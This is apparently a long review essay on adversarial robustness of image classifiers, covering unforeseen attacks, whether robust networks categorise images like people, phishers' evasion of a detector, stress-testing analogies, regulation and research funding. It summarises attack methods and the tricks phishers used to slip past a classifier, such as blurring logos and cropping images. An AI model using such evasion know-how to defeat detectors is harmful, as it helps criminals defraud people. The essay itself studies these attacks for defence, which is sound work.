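Real attackers choose their own methods, so a robust network should ideally withstand attacks its developers did not foresee. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet and six attacks that the networks had not trained on. One attack limited the sum of all the pixel changes, one warped the image and one altered it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The other three added fog, snow or striped noise. A gradient search chose the details of each attack, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes. Random versions of their new attacks barely affected the networks, and light snow placed by the search did more harm than heavy random snow.

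Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so they scored each network against the best that training on the same attack could achieve:

score = 100 × (the network's total accuracy over six strengths of attack) / (the best total accuracy after training on that attack).

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if its developers had known the attack in advance.

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
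|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little protection against unforeseen attacks. That seems too harsh, since training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 tripled the average score against such attacks while lowering clean accuracy by less than three points. But a developer who kept improving the score against ℓ∞ attacks would have made the network easier to attack in other ways. Increasing the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 raised the ℓ∞ score by another 17 points but lowered the average against unforeseen attacks by almost five.

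Resistance to small perturbations carries over less well to rotations. Rusak and colleagues cite an experiment by Engstrom and others in which training against ℓ∞ attacks did not make models more resistant to rotating or shifting an image. They also cite a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that, for one simple classification task, resistance to ℓ∞ changes does not bring resistance to rotations, or vice versa.

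An adversarial patch, a small printed square that an attacker places in the scene, lies even further outside the usual budget. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224-by-224 photograph, but can change the values it covers as much as the attacker likes. If it changes each of them by half the brightness range, its ℓ2 length is

√7,500 × 0.5 ≈ 43.

The largest change within the customary ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet has a length of

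√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1.

The patch is about seven times as long as the spread-out change, and all of it falls in one place. Resistance to the spread-out change therefore gives no direct reason to expect resistance to the patch. Croce and colleagues listed patches among the threats that RobustBench might cover in future, and warned that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment.

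### Do robust networks see as people do?

If adversarial training stops a network from using patterns that people can't see, the network should resemble human vision in other ways too, and there is good evidence that it does to some extent. Tsipras and others displayed the loss gradient of each pixel as a picture. For a standard network the picture looked like noise, while for an adversarially trained one it followed the edges of the object. This makes the gradient easier for a person to interpret, but it can still give an incomplete account of how the network reached its answer.

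The features that robust networks learn also seem useful for other tasks. Salman and others found in 2020 that robust ImageNet networks were less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet, but often did better after further training on a different set of images.

Biological evidence supports the same conclusion. Images designed to change a robust network's response tend to change people's responses too, as Gaziv and colleagues found. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites similar effects on the visual cortex of monkeys, and recent work in which robust networks gave researchers stronger control of neural responses than standard networks did.

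They doubted that these similarities meant that robust networks and people divide images into the same categories. Their test looked for images on which two robust networks disagree and then asked people which network was right. They gave each network a different target label, A or B, and used an image generator to search for a picture x that maximised

p₁(A | x) × p₂(B | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The product is high only if the first network is confident that it sees, say, a lion and the second is confident that it sees a race car. The generator had learned from ImageNet, so its pictures contained object-like forms instead of static.

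Reznik and colleagues paired four robust networks in all six possible ways. With eight possible labels and three images for every combination, this gave 1,008 images. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them by choosing between two labels, so every image received ten judgements.

The four networks agreed with individual participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched individual choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice only near 50% of the time.

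That comparison looks worse for the networks than it is. The two networks in each pair label an image differently, and a participant must choose one of the two labels, so every answer agrees with exactly one network. The agreement rates for a pair must therefore add up to 100%. However human-like the four networks are, their average rate must be 50%, which is exactly the average of the four results (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%).

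Reznik and colleagues reply that the method did not force each network's score to be near 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's probabilities, that network would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%, and its rivals less. They are right, but this means the near-chance scores mainly show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. The scores show little about how close the four are as a group.

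The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, which were not used to make the images, so the method does not predetermine their average agreement with people. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 reached 73.2%, and networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree noticeably more with people.

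So robust networks as a group do not categorise these images as people do, and those ranked higher on the leaderboard are no closer. The size of the gap probably does not apply to ordinary photographs, because the images came from a search for pictures that confuse robust networks, and the 17 may share weaknesses with the four. The experiment also included no standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training had brought the 17 closer to people. Earlier work by Golan and others on digits and CIFAR-10 suggests that it had. When they made images on which a robust network and a standard one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

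Reznik and colleagues' explanation is that a network learns from adversarial training how to label images close to its training photographs, but not where the boundaries between categories should be further away.

### Demonstrations and documented harm

Researchers have repeatedly shown that adversarial examples work on physical objects. Kang and colleagues cite attacks that used patches on stop signs and others that used custom glasses frames against face recognition. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible but not that anyone has a reason to carry it out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice,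 and it was unclear who else would want to.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for deliberate attacks by criminals. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search will miss some cases, and victims may never notice a successful evasion, but these counts are very low compared with the thousands of research papers.

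Apruzzese and colleagues then studied a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector's classifiers examine a picture of each page. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

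The attackers' methods were simple. They altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. On 16 they left out the company's name. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. Apruzzese and colleagues can't rule out that attackers used gradients on any given page, but think it unlikely when simpler methods work.

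A more serious weakness is that their sample contains only pages the detector could not classify with confidence. A well-made adversarial example would have been classified as harmless with high confidence, and no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore strong evidence that criminals evade image classifiers with crude changes, but much weaker evidence that they never use subtle ones.

Later work has not overturned the finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites it and adds that outsiders cannot see a detector's gradients or query it freely. Kang and colleagues mention that advertisers perturb pixels to get past ad-blockers, which would be close to the laboratory attack, but they describe no specific case.

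*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack a malware detector in commercial use. The usual objection is that real attackers do not compute gradients, but the paper points out that a criminal could make random changes, keep whichever worked best and repeat. Robustness to small changes would matter against such an attacker if the changes that worked were small.

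In a large company, the classifier is also only one of several obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues report that a spammer on Facebook must avoid looking like an automated program, then obtain a working account, and then behave enough like an ordinary user before a classifier examines the picture or text. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, which makes it hard to improve an attack by trial and error. Companies must also choose which attacks to address first. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why it should "prioritize this one" when so many other attacks already get past detection.

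### What a better test would measure

Resistance to small perturbations is a fair guide to how a network copes with random noise and with slight changes between video frames, if the networks compared have similar ordinary accuracy. It gives some protection against unfamiliar attacks, provided that developers don't pursue the largest possible perturbation budget. It is a poor guide to accuracy on new photographs, and robust networks still differ from people in how they categorise images. Nobody has established whether it predicts losses to criminals.

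A developer worried about accidents could test more directly by collecting images from the place where the system will work, over enough time to include bad weather and faulty cameras, and comparing each robust network with the best available standard network on those images. The test should cover several degrees of each change, because a single average can hide the point at which a network starts to fail. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* notes that most benchmarks for distribution shift don't examine different degrees separately. If the system can hand over to a person, the test should also record how often the network is confidently wrong.

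The most useful measure of resistance to attackers is how much money and time they need to defeat the whole system. Researchers often count queries to the model, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, the winners needed only 320 queries and the third-placed entrant 608. But the winners were two professionals who finished on the last of 42 days, whereas the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12. Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the attack with fewer queries took eight times as much working time. Testers could instead give skilled people a budget of money and days, let them use any method, and record how much of the budget they used for each success.

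An experiment could test whether laboratory scores predict real losses. A company could build several versions of a phishing detector that differ in robust accuracy but match in clean accuracy, and send each a random share of real traffic. Analysts would check a random sample of the pages each version approved, including those it approved with confidence. If the versions with higher robust accuracy let fewer phishing pages through, funders would have the evidence they now lack. If the rates were the same, the case for robustness research in that field would have to rest on the threat from future attackers.

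## How far the comparison with engineering stress tests holds

Regulators certify an airliner before it has a safety record, relying partly on tests that load its structure more heavily than any flight should. Some researchers describe adversarial attacks in similar terms. In the lecture *Machine Learning*, Mądry listed the ways attackers can exploit models, asked "Are we doomed?" and answered no. He suggested thinking of the adversarial side of the subject as "stress-testing our solutions".

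Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, borrowed the term "stress test" for language models. They wrote that a stress test in engineering runs a system "beyond normal operational capacity" to find weaknesses and confirm that it meets its specification. Their models had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, a task on which guessing would score 33%. When they added "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence, which leaves the right answer unchanged, the accuracy of the best model fell from 74.2% to 47.2%.

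The test exposed a real weakness, but four extra words don't increase the load on a model the way a stronger gust increases the load on a structure. The sentence was odd but hardly more difficult for a person. Whether attacks on neural networks deserve as much confidence as engineering stress tests depends on what makes those stress tests informative.

### Wings and crash tests

An airliner's limit load is the greatest load that engineers expect it to meet in service. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing, but the rule does not require engineers to load the wing until it breaks.

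In March 2010, Boeing applied the ultimate load to a 787, bending its wings upward by about 25 feet (Boeing, 2010). According to FlightGlobal, the test took more than two hours and produced thousands of measurements every second. Boeing analysed them before announcing that the plane had passed.

The result is informative because engineers know roughly what loads to expect. Section 25.301 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to check their load calculations against flight measurements unless their methods are already known to be reliable. A wing that carries a large upward load will also carry a smaller one, but repeated small loads can still weaken it, so Boeing ran a separate fatigue test on a whole airframe, along with more than 100,000 smaller tests. The test rig also pushes on the wing much as air does, and the test involves no search for the weakest rivet.

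Car crash tests use a fixed scenario instead of adding a margin. Under the US federal standard for frontal crashes, a car carrying belted dummies hits a rigid wall at up to 35 miles per hour, and a head-injury score from each dummy's sensors must not exceed 700. Injury research links the dummy's readings to harm in people. But carmakers know the scenario in advance and can design for it. In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in a crash involving the driver's front corner. When it repeated the crash on the passenger's side, only one would have earned the same rating. Neural networks that resist only the attack they were trained on have a similar fault.

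### Fuzzing and fault injection

A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach a new part of the code and modify them further. Fault injection deliberately breaks part of a system, for example by flipping a bit in memory or dropping a network message, to see whether the rest can handle the fault. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists fuzzing among the methods for checking the robustness of neural networks.

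Software has no load that rises smoothly from easy to hard. A program may accept a million-character input and crash on one of 17 characters. Testers therefore usually pass a program when it meets a stopping rule, such as no new crashes after a set number of hours. A pass shows only that this amount of searching found nothing, and the same is true of a failed attack on a neural network.

Repairing a model differs from repairing conventional software, however. A programmer who finds a crash can usually trace it to a few lines of code, correct them and run the same input again. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) points out that developers instead repair a model by retraining it on additional data, often the inputs the test produced. Retraining changes weights that affect many other answers, so it may cause new failures. Developers then need to repeat all the tests, including those the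 old model passed.

### Searching for the likeliest collision

Adaptive stress testing is closer to an adversarial attack because an algorithm searches for failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

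For encounters between two aircraft, their simulator took starting positions and pilots' typical manoeuvres from a statistical model built on radar records of US air traffic. The search algorithm then influenced what the simulated pilots did at each second, aiming for the highest total of

(bonus for a near-collision, or minus the closest distance if there was none) + Σ log p(event).

The sum at the end lowers the score for unlikely events. Without it, the algorithm could make a pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last moment, which no warning system could prevent.

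The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters and exposed a flaw in how ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. All three could receive conflicting messages and end up with the same instruction, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on it.

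The 18% comes from a search for failures, so it does not estimate risk. In a simulation of almost six million encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 0.017%. The search therefore found failures about a thousand times as often as random sampling would have. Lee and colleagues also warn that a failure may still exist when a search finds none.

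The tests had no pass mark. Some of the failures required a pilot to fly suddenly and aggressively towards the other aircraft. The designers had to weigh earlier intervention by ACAS X against more unnecessary alerts for pilots. Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. Searching from 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, and the reverse search found 39 on which only TCAS failed. In September 2018, the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, although testers had shown that it could fail.

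### What a norm-bounded attack has in common with these tests

An attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change is a special case of Lee and colleagues' method. Suppose the only hazard is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added independently to every value in an image. The log-probability of a change δ is then

log p(δ) = constant − ‖δ‖² / 2σ²,

where ‖δ‖ is its ℓ2 length. The likeliest failure is therefore the nearest one. An ℓ∞ budget corresponds to a different assumption, that all changes within the budget are equally likely and larger ones never happen. Adversarial attacks thus already contain a model of the hazard, but it resembles faint static more than fog, glare or a criminal with an image editor. Lee and colleagues took theirs from radar records.

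| Test | Do testers know the range of loads? | Does passing a hard test imply passing easier ones? | What connects the test to service? | Does the test resemble the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner wing | Yes | Mostly, apart from fatigue | Structural theory and flight measurements | Yes |
| Car crash | Partly, from accident records | Only for similar crashes | Research on injuries | Yes, for one kind of crash |
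| Fuzzing | No | No | The program under test is the one in use | Yes, if attackers also use fuzzers |
| Adaptive stress testing | Yes, if the traffic model is accurate | No | A simulator and traffic records | Yes, but it selects the worst likely cases |
| Norm-bounded attack | No, the budget is a convention | Yes, for changes under the same norm | Very little | Only if the hazard is small changes to input values |

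In a norm-bounded attack, every change that a budget of 4/255 allows is also within a budget of 8/255, so a network that is robust at the larger budget must be robust at the smaller one. The same inference is less reliable for a wing, which can survive one large load and still fail from fatigue under repeated smaller ones, whereas images have no equivalent of fatigue. But the inference for networks holds only when both budgets use the same norm and the network is truly robust at the larger one, which a failed attack does not establish.

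The perturbation budget is a bigger difficulty for the comparison. A 2018 survey, *Adversarial Examples*, compares robustness to a safety factor but objects that engineers apply safety factors only where they know some limits and have shown that behaviour within them is safe. To use a factor of 1.5 for images, testers would first have to measure the limit load, which here is the largest change expected in normal use. If dirt, compression and sensor noise never changed a pixel value by more than four brightness steps, for example, they could set the budget at six. Without such a measurement for a given system, nobody can say what margin the customary eight steps provide.

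The survey adds that safety is a property of a whole system, not of an algorithm. If an employee checks every answer, the system can be safe even when its classifier is easy to fool.

### Equal scores, different networks

Boeing bent the wings of one test airframe, and the result applied to the other airframes because the factory builds them all to the same design. Training models with the same recipe does not guarantee that they will behave alike. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a training process as underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

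They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D.

With β = 0.4 and D = 5, the rate is 0.2 a day. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, it is also 0.2. The early data therefore fit both versions equally well. But the largest share of the population infected at once is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD,

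which is about 15% for the first pair and 30% for the second. More early data of the same kind would not settle which is right.

Image classifiers have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same settings except for the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
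|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Severely altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of such networks would score between 75.7% and 76.1% on ordinary photographs, but between 15% and 25% on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the two scores, so a developer could not have used ordinary accuracy to pick the networks that did better on pixelated images. A larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, did much better on average. Its scores varied less on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but on images with altered contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than twice that of the ResNet-50.

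The choice of seed can matter under deliberate attack as well as under pixelation. The two TRADES networks that Li and colleagues compared also differed only in their random starting points, and they scored 20% and 10% under AutoAttack. In a mathematical model of a simple network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small shift chosen against one version could triple its error while barely affecting another version with the same ordinary accuracy.

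A stress test therefore applies to one set of trained weights. Exact copies of those weights will behave alike, so software is more uniform than aircraft in this respect. But developers who retrain a model, even with the same recipe, should test it again. D'Amour and colleagues also recommend designing tests for each use instead of adopting a standard benchmark. They want tests that "crisply represent requirements" (quoted in Datanami, 2020), such as how well a medical model works at a new hospital. They admit that covering the possible failures is "a major challenge" (quoted in Discover's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*).

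### Weather and opponents

A classifier may face an opponent who deliberately looks for its weaknesses, whereas the wind, traffic and corrosion that a bridge must withstand are not directed at its weakest joint. A safety factor therefore gives less assurance against such an opponent.

Suppose a load varies around zero along a bell curve, and a part fails when the load exceeds three standard deviations. It will fail in about one trial in 740. Making the part 1.5 times as strong raises the limit to 4.5 standard deviations and reduces accidental failures about 400-fold, to one trial in 290,000. But an opponent who can choose the load only has to push 50% harder to break the stronger part. Such margins work well against weather because extreme weather is rare. They help against an opponent only if pushing harder takes more effort or resources, or makes the attack easier to detect.

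One reply, from Mądry's lecture, is that security engineers already test against opponents who choose the weakest point. He recommends following their standard methods by testing each defence with several adaptive attacks and inviting the public to break it. Some security products also have pass marks. To earn Underwriters Laboratories' TL-30 rating, a safe's door and front face must keep out skilled testers with ordinary tools for 30 minutes of working time. The TL-30X6 rating covers all six sides. Both ratings measure the attackers' effort and let them choose the weakest point on the surfaces covered. A norm-bounded test instead limits the size of the change to the input and usually gives the attacker full knowledge of the network.

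Engineers also design for worst cases when there is no opponent. In a keynote at NIST, Mądry recommended robust control theory as a guide to using machine learning where safety is critical. Robust control engineers specify a set of possible disturbances and design a controller that stays stable under all of them. Adversarial training has the same form, so robust control is a better analogy than the wing. Engineers must still choose the right set of disturbances, but for a physical machine they can usually base that choice on measurements.

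### Who sets the pass mark

The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that testing needs a standard a product could fail. A manufacturer can rate a metal rod for a certain weight, time and temperature range, and the rod passes or fails for a given use. The essay says machine-learning models have no comparable standard, and that checking their safety is "meaningless" without one. One reader replied that a rod is equally strong whether or not a standard exists. Another argued that a failed attempt to make a model do something dangerous is still evidence that doing so is hard.

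The readers are right that tests can be informative without a standard, but without one, nobody can say how much evidence is enough. The essay's criticism applies only partly to adversarial testing of image classifiers. Such testing defines failure exactly, but it doesn't set a score that qualifies a network for a particular use.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. It directs the European Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Talluri credits Panfili and others with the first systematic comparison of the article's wording with the terms robustness researchers use, and says they found legal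 difficulties in turning the article into technical standards.

As adopted in 2024, the Act scheduled these requirements to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and the second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, the techniques that produce certificates. Neither part sets a score that a network must reach, so a developer could follow both and still report very low robust accuracy.

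Aviation comes closest to having a numerical requirement, but that requirement applies to the aircraft's functions rather than to a neural network. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable, and robust in adverse conditions, but leaves them to propose the measures and thresholds. An applicant would have to work out how often the network may fail, given the aircraft's other safeguards, and then show that its failure rate in the conditions it will meet, which robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure, stays within that limit.

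## What has been spent on robustness research, and what more money could buy

In 2019, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, said that less than 1% of AI research and development money was going to AI security, according to C4ISRNet's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019). He compared AI with the computer systems of the 1980s, whose built-in weaknesses engineers are still patching. Such a small share wouldn't prove that more spending is worthwhile, but it would suggest that some of the easier discoveries remain to be made.

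### How small is the share?

Matheny's figure is hard to check. It covered AI security in general, including attacks that recover a model's training data, and its meaning depends on whether the total includes what companies spend on their own products. Public grants are easier to count. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had published no breakdown of its AI grants by subject, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated one. It took a random sample of 500 grants from NSF's computing directorate, 100 for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, and classified them from their titles and abstracts.

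Robustness received about 6% of the directorate's AI money, three times as much as interpretability or fairness. The category included work on attacks, unfamiliar conditions and other safety risks. Many of the 500 grants did not concern AI, so the estimate probably rests on fewer than 30 robustness grants. NSF as a whole was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI, so if the same share held throughout, robustness in this broad sense received about $48 million. Programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, spent only about $20 million a year in total, so more than half of the robustness money must have come through ordinary grants.

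Counts of papers give a lower figure. The 2026 post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences since 2019. The model put 2,328 of them under AI safety and 298 of those under adversarial robustness, or 0.5% of the total. The true share must be higher, because only papers already classified as AI safety could be counted as robustness, and there was a separate class for reliability. For example, the model found only nine safety papers of any kind for 2019, though Athalye and colleagues had examined nine defences from a single conference the year before.

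Broader counts also put safety research at a few per cent of AI research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory put it at 2%, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. After adding data for 2023, the group found rapid growth but titled its update *Still a drop in the bucket*.

The 6% and Matheny's "less than one percent" can both be right, because private investment in AI is much larger than public funding and little of that private money may go to security. Researchers had written thousands of papers on adversarial examples by 2020, so neither figure shows that research on small image perturbations is neglected.

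### Philanthropic grants

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, made a series of grants for adversarial robustness research as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists one of these grants.

| Recipient | Researcher | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Mądry | $1,430,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
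| University of Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 over three years | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | $343,235 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
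| Stanford | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

These seven grants total about $3.6 million. Catherine Olsson, who in 2019 had distinguished unsolved research problems from real threats, investigated four of the grants. Raghunathan's grant followed earlier support in August 2021.

The Stanford gift has the fullest rationale. Open Philanthropy wrote that machine-learning security "probes worst-case performance of learned models", and that this was a promising way to ensure that models do the right thing "in a generalizable way". It also considered Tramèr a very strong student, and hoped that more money for subjects related to AI safety would give the field "a small nudge". The claim about generalising is open to doubt for image perturbations, since networks that resist them often do worse on new photographs, but the case for supporting a promising student doesn't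 depend on it.

### Federal programmes

DARPA announced its main programme on the subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in early 2019. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), DARPA described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" about whether defences could keep up with attacks. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and DARPA wanted ones that worked against broad categories of attack.

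| Programme | Period | Known funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | Fiscal 2018 to 2020 | $58.8 million | Safety guarantees for autonomous systems that learn |
| GARD (DARPA) | 2019 to 2024 | $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 | Defences against deceptive inputs, and ways to test them |
| SABER (DARPA) | Announced in 2025, for 24 months | | Attacks on military systems already in development or use |
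| AI Forge (DARPA and NSF) | From 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness |

The Assured Autonomy figure is a three-year total from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), and the last year's amount is a request. The programme included formal verification and monitors that detect distribution shift, so it was considerably wider than research on adversarial examples. The GARD figure comes from DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), which also reports that DARPA requested no money for the programme for fiscal 2025 because it was ending. For comparison, DARPA said it had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 in AI Next, its wider AI campaign.

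DARPA changed its approach with SABER, whose teams are to attack ground and aerial vehicles in realistic exercises. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA explained that most attacks had been demonstrated in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, so the results might not carry over to military operations. Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same complaint about academic research seven years earlier.

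AI Forge is the programme that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for. Eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met in January 2026 to agree on the problems. DARPA then published 15 research challenges, five of them on robustness, and plans to revise the list every six months. DARPA later received nearly 130 responses from universities.

The awards are large but short. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, describes 12-month projects and a first-round limit of $1.5 million, which covers salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. A university may enter one proposal per round. The site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so it is too early to judge what the programme has achieved. A year is enough to build a test or rebuild someone else's defence, but it is a short time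 to find out why networks are fragile. The philanthropic grants allowed three years.

NSF also continues to make individual awards. According to a Russian news report, *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (Darth Sahara, 2026), it gave Indiana University $1.18 million to look for weaknesses in the open models that scientists use. The report lists leaked patient data, hidden backdoors and malicious instructions in prompts as risks. Like AI Forge, the award funds AI security work that is largely unrelated to changing pixels.

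### What the grants produced

GARD's clearest results are tools for testing. DARPA (2021) describes four that its researchers released to the public:

- Armory, a platform for running defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a data set for studying printed patches that fool object detectors
- a collection of deliberately broken defences from Google Research, on which people can practise finding faults

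The last of these addresses a problem that money can clearly help with, which is that many researchers had tested their own defences badly. The toolbox began outside GARD, but the programme added data sets and evaluation methods to it.

It is less clear that GARD produced the defences it set out to find. A DARPA official said in 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, but the best defences available may still have been weak. In 2025, DARPA said nobody had a well-developed way to assess AI systems already on the battlefield, so GARD's testbed had evidently not filled that gap.

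An earlier grant shows why a detector that does well in tests may be of little use in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, funded Fuxin Li at Oregon State University with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Marquart (2017), in *Making Deep Learning More Robust*, reports that Li's team could detect 90% of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of ordinary images. If one image in 100 were an attack, then among 10,000 images the detector would catch 90 of the 100 attacks but could raise up to 990 false alarms, or 11 for every attack caught. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to evade it along with the classifier.

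Tramèr is the strongest example in favour of funding individual researchers. He later led the 2020 study that circumvented thirteen published defences, and he co-authored the paper by Rando and colleagues on the field's lack of progress. If the $100,000 gift made any of this work possible, it was very good value. But Open Philanthropy chose him because he was already doing excellent work, and he might well have done the same without the money.

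The same difficulty affects the larger grants. A funder that picks researchers who are already successful will probably see successful research afterwards, whether or not its money made a difference. Mądry's group published its method of adversarial training in 2017, Wagner helped break the ICLR defences in 2018, and Schmidt and Tsipras had published influential work on the limits of robust training by 2019, all before the grants in the table.

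Acknowledgements in papers don't show how much has been spent on robustness research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 safety papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. But these papers cover all of AI safety, and a credit shows only that the researchers received money. Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from elsewhere. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list.

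Funders could get better evidence of whether their money makes a difference by following the applicants they narrowly reject. AI Forge invites a selected group of teams to present their proposals and then chooses among them. If the teams just above the cut-off later produced much more useful work than those just below it, the funding was probably the reason. One round would include too few teams to be conclusive, but the programme plans a new round about every six months.

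### Would companies pay anyway?

A company that sells an AI product has good reason to stop customers from breaking it. According to Stassis (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thinks companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation. Companies also publish a good deal of safety research. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers in the conference count, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51.

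Some leading AI developers also joined with philanthropies in late 2023 to set up a shared fund of more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is about what DARPA requested for GARD in a single year. Several of the grants pay for tests of what AI agents could do in cyberattacks or other large-scale harm, rather than tests of whether the models themselves resist attack.

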